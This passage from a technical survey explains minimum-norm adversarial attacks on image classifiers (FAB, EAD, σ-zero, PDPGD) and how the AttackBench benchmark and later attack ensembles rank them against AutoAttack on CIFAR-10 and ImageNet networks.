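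The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which later became part of AutoAttack, starts from the original image and corrects DeepFool's main weakness. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that DeepFool has no incentive to stay close to the original. At each step, FAB does the following:

1. Approximate the nearest boundary by a flat one, as DeepFool does.
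2. Find the closest points on it to the current image and to the original image, within the pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, slightly overshooting the boundary. The nearer the current image is to the boundary, the less weight the original's point gets.
4. If the label has changed, record the result and go 10% of the way back to the original image.

On the two-pixel classifier where DeepFool stopped at a distance of 0.2, the shortest successful perturbation was 0.137 long. With a 5% overshoot, FAB's first three successful perturbations have lengths of 0.210, 0.184 and 0.164. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its result.

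Croce and Hein count one backward pass per step, but FAB needs the gradient of every class score. In the ALMA comparison, 1,000 steps of FAB on a CIFAR-10 image took 10,000 backward passes, and the median perturbation size was 0.41. DDN and FMN reached 0.42 and 0.40 with only 1,000 backward passes each. On ImageNet, the comparison used the targeted version of FAB, which avoids computing 1,000 gradients per step. It matched ALMA's median of 0.35 but failed on about 1% of the images.

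### Changing fewer values

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the Carlini–Wagner attack to L1 by adding a term to its objective:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

EAD, short for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks", still searches over nine values of c, so it does not shorten the search. It introduces a new way to handle the L1 term, whose slope jumps at zero. After each gradient step on the other two terms, it moves every changed value back towards the original by β and restores any value within β of the original, so many changes become exactly zero. The standard form of this method would shrink each change by β times the step size. EAD shrinks it by β itself, which at the initial step size of 0.01 acts like an L1 weight 100 times larger than the one in the objective.

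Carlini and Wagner's tanh variables did not work for this problem. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 size only from 22.5 to 22.3 with these variables, but from 22.6 to 13.6 with EAD. On ImageNet with random targets, EAD's perturbations had an average L1 size of 41, compared with 232 for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, but their average L2 size was more than twice as large (1.60 against 0.71). Faster attacks have since found perturbations with smaller L1 sizes. In the ALMA comparison on CIFAR-10, FMN's median L1 size was 3.6 after 100 gradients, while EAD's was 5.4 after more than 2,000.

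Primal-dual attacks combine a shrinking step like EAD's with a learned weight like ALMA's. They optimise the perturbation and the weight at the same time, changing the perturbation to lower the weighted sum and raising the weight on the label condition while the label is still correct. Matyasko and Chau's *PDPGD* (2021) reports an L2 size of 0.38 to 0.39 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, slightly below DDN's 0.40. For L0 it uses a smoother measure instead, which does not set the smallest changes exactly to zero.

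Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, designed an attack specifically for L0. They replace the count of changed values with a smooth sum:

Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.3 as 0.99. Minimising the sum therefore pushes small changes towards zero, while large ones can grow with almost no effect on it. The attack adds this sum, divided by the number of pixel values, to a margin loss that is zero once the label is wrong.

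The attack doesn't need the constant c because it rescales every gradient so that the largest entry is 1. Before the attack succeeds, the margin loss dominates the gradient's direction. Afterwards, only the smooth count has a gradient, and rescaling turns it into a full-sized step.

With the smooth count alone, the attack changes every value a little. So after each step, σ-zero also undoes all changes smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises while the image fools the classifier and falls otherwise.

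The table below gives the median number of changed values with 1,000 steps, counting each colour value separately. The last two columns give seconds per image. The Brendel attack starts from an image that the network already mislabels.

| Network | FMN | Brendel | σ-zero | Brendel time | σ-zero time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 29 | 19 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ | 26 | 16 | 11 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
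| CIFAR-10, trained for L1 | 52 | 34 | 32 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 232 | 1.2 |

PDPGD changed 63 and 75 values on the two CIFAR-10 networks, and EAD changed 90 and 800. Cinà and colleagues also tested attacks that work within a fixed L0 budget. σ-zero had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 22 of the 26 settings in their main comparison, and was less than two percentage points behind in the other four.

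### How concentrated an L1 perturbation has to be

L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values, but an L1 budget does not require this. On the example classifier, darkening one outer pixel by 0.3 reaches the boundary, and so does darkening both by 0.15, because the total change is the same and the two pixels have equal weights. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, the outer pixels can take only 0.2 of the total, and the remaining 0.1 must go to the middle pixel, which has half the weight. The margin then falls by 0.5 instead of the necessary 0.6.

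In 2026, Shirian and colleagues measured how much such a cap lowers attack success rates on real networks. They ran L1 versions of Auto-PGD and FMN, and SLIDE, another gradient attack for L1, with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 on each colour value. For each of 18 pairings of an attack with an ordinary network, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

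A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 cases. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any value fell by about 80% and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values. Auto-PGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on 85.0% of the images with a cap of 4/255, compared with 89.0% without one. The capped perturbations remained much more spread out than uncapped ones with the same total change.

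The attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded on 91.9% of the images. When Shirian and her colleagues instead ran it without a cap and clipped the finished perturbations, it succeeded on 3.8%. Similarly, on the example classifier with a cap of 0.15, clipping a single change of 0.3 loses half of its effect, whereas a search under the cap can move the other half to the second outer pixel.

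The 97% figure is high partly because some of the uncapped runs were weak. On ViT-B/16, for example, Auto-PGD's success rate at the selected cap of 4/255 was 106% of its uncapped rate but only 85% of its best rate, which was 78.75% of images at a cap of 32/255.

On two networks adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations, Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, as one might expect if the training had made them resistant to small changes spread over many values. But on the one trained on ImageNet, SLIDE lost no success under a cap of 4/255, so the need for concentrated changes depends on the attack as well as the network.

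## How close attacks come to the smallest perturbation: benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The papers that introduced DDN, FMN, ALMA and the other fast attacks used different networks, settings and computing limits, so their results are hard to compare. A fair ranking needs the same conditions for every attack and a reference to measure the attacks against. The true minimum distances would serve as that reference, but nobody knows them for networks of useful size. AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, instead uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds for each image. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the same idea to build combinations of attacks that compete with AutoAttack.

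### Robustness at every budget

A minimum-norm attack gives each image a distance, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found, or 0 if the network already mislabels the image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with a distance above ε. Plotting it against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve, which starts at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls to zero. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed using such curves instead of reporting results at a single ε.

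A single ε can be misleading because the curves of two networks may cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one ε. They then attacked four robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured these error rates:

| L∞ budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin regularisation with adversarial training | Margin regularisation for several norms |
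|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The adversarially trained network has the lowest error rate at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10 papers, so an author could make adversarial training look like the best or the worst of the four methods by choosing the budget. PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the true curves may cross at other points.

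### The Attack Optimality Index

The same problem arises when we compare attacks. Suppose that attacks P and Q run on five images, one of which the network already mislabels. For the other four, they find these distances:

| Image | P | Q | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attack Q looks stronger than attack P at ε = 0.2, where robust accuracy is 40% under Q and 60% under P, but P looks stronger at ε = 0.4, where robust accuracy is 20% under P and 40% under Q.

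The Attack Optimality Index uses the whole curve. (Cinà and colleagues call it optimality, and the longer name comes from Scionis and colleagues.) The best distance for each image gives a curve of its own, the attack frontier. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, here 0.5, and let ρ be the network's ordinary accuracy, here 0.8. The index is then

(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the frontier)

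with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. The term ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. The area under any of these curves is simply the average distance, with every distance above ε₀ cut down to ε₀. For P that is (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.26. It is 0.28 for Q and 0.24 for the frontier. P therefore scores (0.40 − 0.26)/(0.40 − 0.24) = 87.5%, and Q scores 75%.

An attack can have an index near 100% even if some of its perturbations are much longer than necessary. If image 4 needed a perturbation of 5 and both attacks found it, ε₀ would rise to 5 and P would score 99.3%, although P's perturbation for image 2 would still be 50% too long. A few very robust images can push every attack's score towards 100%, so differences of a point or less may still matter.

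### AttackBench

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. (The AttackBench project page counts 815 comparisons, but the numbers of implementations and networks in the paper multiply out to 650.)

Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image, where a forward pass and a backward pass each count as one query. The benchmark wraps the network in a program that counts the queries. Once an image reaches the limit, the program returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can make no further progress. The program also saves the best perturbation from any step, which avoids penalising implementations that return only the last one.

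Fixed-budget attacks need a search over ε to produce a minimum distance. AttackBench doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has bracketed the smallest successful value, then narrows the interval by bisection. All ten runs must share the 2,000 queries. The three best attacks for each measure, by average index, were:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
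| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | Auto-PGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9%, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1%, basic iterative method 97.3% |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5%, basic iterative method 94.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

VFGA is an L0 attack that stops as soon as it succeeds. It needed only about 400 queries per image on CIFAR-10, but it failed on over a third of the ImageNet images.

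Auto-PGD and the basic iterative method (2016) were designed for a fixed budget, but with a search over ε, both can compete surprisingly well with attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the attacks that consistently lead. Members of the AttackBench team developed three of the strong attacks (σ-zero, DDN and FMN), so an independent repetition would be useful, even though the team's code is public and the index leaves little room for judgement.

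Nearly all the leading attacks rescale or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the length of the step. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and only a few use Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner preferred. AttackBench did not test the effect of removing any of these shared features.

### Where the Carlini–Wagner attack ranks

The Carlini–Wagner attack is not among the five best for any measure. The extended version of the AttackBench paper, also by Cinà and colleagues, gives the index for every CIFAR-10 network. AdvLib and CleverHans in the table are attack libraries. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

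| Network | DDN, L2 | Carlini–Wagner L2, AdvLib | Carlini–Wagner L2, CleverHans | Carlini–Wagner L∞, AdvLib | FGSM, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| Trained for provable robustness | 88.7% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 77.0% | 84.1% |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 97.9% | 81.3% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 62.1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2% | 79.0% | 61.2% | 81.4% | 51.8% |
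| Adversarially trained with extra data | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 60.3% |
| Average | 92.9% | 81.8% | 78.3% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Under L2, the attack scores within about two points of DDN on the ordinary network but far below it on the one trained for provable robustness. On average, it ranks in the middle, behind PGD and the basic iterative method but well ahead of DeepFool (40.6%). Under L∞, it does no better on average than FGSM with a search over ε. The score of 0.6% is unlikely to reflect the algorithm, because another library's version scored 61.7% on the same network.

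AttackBench limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to about 1,000 gradient steps in total for the descent and the search for c, whereas their code allows up to 90,000. The ranking is therefore good evidence that newer attacks are more efficient, but it does not show how close the original gets to the smallest perturbation with its full search. The benchmark's six L0 implementations do not include Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack.

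### One attack, several implementations

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. For L1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scores 91% with the original code and 26% with the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of repeating each run from five random starting points, which uses up the queries before the search reaches small values of ε.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. The loss alone probably doesn't explain gaps of nearly 60 points, because the original code scored 92.9% and 97.5% on the CIFAR-10 networks.

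The team also found programming errors. The original code for Brendel's boundary attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. This error may have kept Rony's group from including the attack in their ALMA comparison. One version of DeepFool and one of FMN can also crash.

TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD ran on batches of CIFAR-10 images without crashing, but it made only one forward pass, computed no gradients and fooled the networks on no further images. When it attacked one image at a time under L∞, it was among the best. The extended paper lists scores between 56% and 71% for the failed L2 runs, although the formula gives zero for an attack that finds nothing. The scores of attacks that often fail are therefore unreliable, but this should hardly affect the leaders, most of which succeeded on at least 98% of the images.

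### Combining attacks under a query limit

No attack in AttackBench reached an index of 100%, so even the best attacks missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. Scionis and colleagues therefore asked which combination of attacks gets closest to the frontier for a given number of queries.

Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: DDN, FMN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, the related PDGD, and a new version of Auto-PGD. Each can also target nine wrong classes, and most can restart from five random points. The pool omits the original Carlini–Wagner attack but includes successors such as ALMA, which also uses a penalty.

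The new attack, APGD_min, looks for the smallest perturbation in one run instead of repeating Auto-PGD at different budgets:

1. Estimate the distance to the boundary from the gradient, as FMN does, and use it as the first radius.
2. Take an Auto-PGD step and project the perturbation to the radius.
3. If the attack has succeeded, shrink the radius towards the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise enlarge it. These changes become smaller as the run goes on.
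4. Scale the step size in proportion to the radius.
5. At Auto-PGD's checkpoints, halve the step size and return to the best adversarial example if progress has been poor.

To choose the combination, Scionis and colleagues used 17 of their 30 defended networks and kept 13 for testing. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks. At each stage it considers giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100 and up to 1,000 per run, and picks the option that raises the average index most per added query. An option that adds 0.4 points for 200 queries, for instance, beats one that adds 1 point for 1,000. The procedure produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each an extension of the one before. The largest divides its queries as follows:

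| Measure | Queries per attack, including restarts and targeted runs |
|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| L1 | APGD_min 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGD_min 2,900 |
| L∞ | APGD_min 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN receives no queries, although it led the L2 ranking in AttackBench. The procedure gives an attack credit only for images on which it improves on the attacks already in the ensemble, so even an attack that is strong everywhere can be redundant. ALMA is the opposite case. Its average L2 index on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench was only 76% because it did badly on two of the five networks, but it scored over 98% on the ordinary network and the one trained with extra data.

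### The comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 1,000 images for each of the 13 held-out networks, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. AutoAttack tests only whether it can cause an image to be misclassified at a given ε, so they ran it at ten values of ε per network and joined the results with straight lines.

They also compared robust accuracy at a single ε, the usual value for each dataset and norm. These values are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last two columns give the number of networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

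| Measure | AutoAttack's average index | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | At least as good by index | At least as good at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The L2 result is the most convincing, because the ensemble wins by both measures. At the usual ε, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy fell to 15.5% under the ensemble and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Even the 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at that ε.

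For L∞, AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points at the usual ε, or two images in a thousand. Four of the ensemble's five successes there were ties. The ensemble's advantage by index is also small enough for the straight lines approximating AutoAttack's curve to matter, because they make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever its true curve falls below them.

The ensemble also used more computation at the usual ε. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, and averaged between 192 and 6,691 queries per image for L∞, depending on the network. But one run of the ensemble gives the whole curve, while AutoAttack has to be run again for each new ε. AutoAttack still looks like the better choice for measuring robust accuracy only at 8/255.

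Evaluators can also use the ensembles to reject a weak defence early, because more queries can only lower its curve. If the curve after 4,000 queries is already below that of an established defence after 12,000, running the rest of the ensemble cannot reverse the order. A different attack still could, by lowering the established defence's curve.

### How the order of defences changes with ε

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences with AutoAttack at different budgets, the order changed. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under L∞.

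Which of two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust depends on the perturbation budget, so testing at a single budget can mislead. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues keeps 70.3% accuracy under the largest ensemble, while a network by Maini and colleagues, trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, keeps 58.9%. At larger budgets, Maini's network is more accurate.

Scionis and colleagues define a Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing an ε. For each image, they take the largest distance any defence achieves under the ensemble. These distances form a defence frontier, and a network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. For L2, Maini's network scores 60.4% and Wang's 59.5%, which reverses their order at ε = 0.5.

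The index does not require choosing a single budget, but it still involves a choice about which budgets matter. The area under a curve is the average distance, so a large gain on a few very robust images can outweigh smaller losses on many others. Wang's network is still the better choice for a user who expects only perturbations below 0.5.

The choice of norm matters even more. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, adversarially trained for L∞, ranks first of 20 under L∞ but 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. On ImageNet, however, three networks by Singh and colleagues stay in the top four under all four norms.

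### Adversarial examples that the whole pool misses

The index measures how close an attack comes to the best one in the pool, which may be far from the true minimum. If a third attack joined P and Q and found perturbations of size 0.1 for images 2 and 3, P's score would fall from 87.5% to 58%, although its own results had not changed. Comparisons between two attacks on one network are safer, because both scores use the same frontier and the attack with the smaller area always scores higher.

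On small networks, we can use exact solvers to check how close a pool of attacks comes to the smallest perturbation. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared the best result from seven attacks with the true minimum distance on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The pool's average overestimate ranged from 2.04% to 4.65%. This is encouraging compared with the 11.6% gap that Carlini and colleagues found for the Carlini–Wagner attack alone, though the two experiments used different networks. We cannot infer the gap on an ImageNet network from either result.

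The held-out test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar defences, because 11 of the 13 held-out networks share a source or some authors with one of the 17 used to build the ensembles. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two sets, which is unsurprising given this overlap.

Gradient masking is a more serious limit. Every attack in both pools relies on gradients, and if they all fail for the same reason, the frontier will be too high and their scores will still look good. AttackBench includes one network that masks gradients, the k-winners-take-all defence. On it, AdvLib's Auto-PGD has an L2 index of 95.8%, while FAB scores about 1%. The high score means only that Auto-PGD did nearly as well as the best of the gradient attacks. Tramèr's group broke this defence with an attack that relies on random sampling, and neither pool contains one like it.

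Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not reliably evaluate defences that mask gradients, and suggest adding attacks that do not use gradients. AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack, so it can reveal gradient masking in an unfamiliar defence when the new ensembles would miss it.
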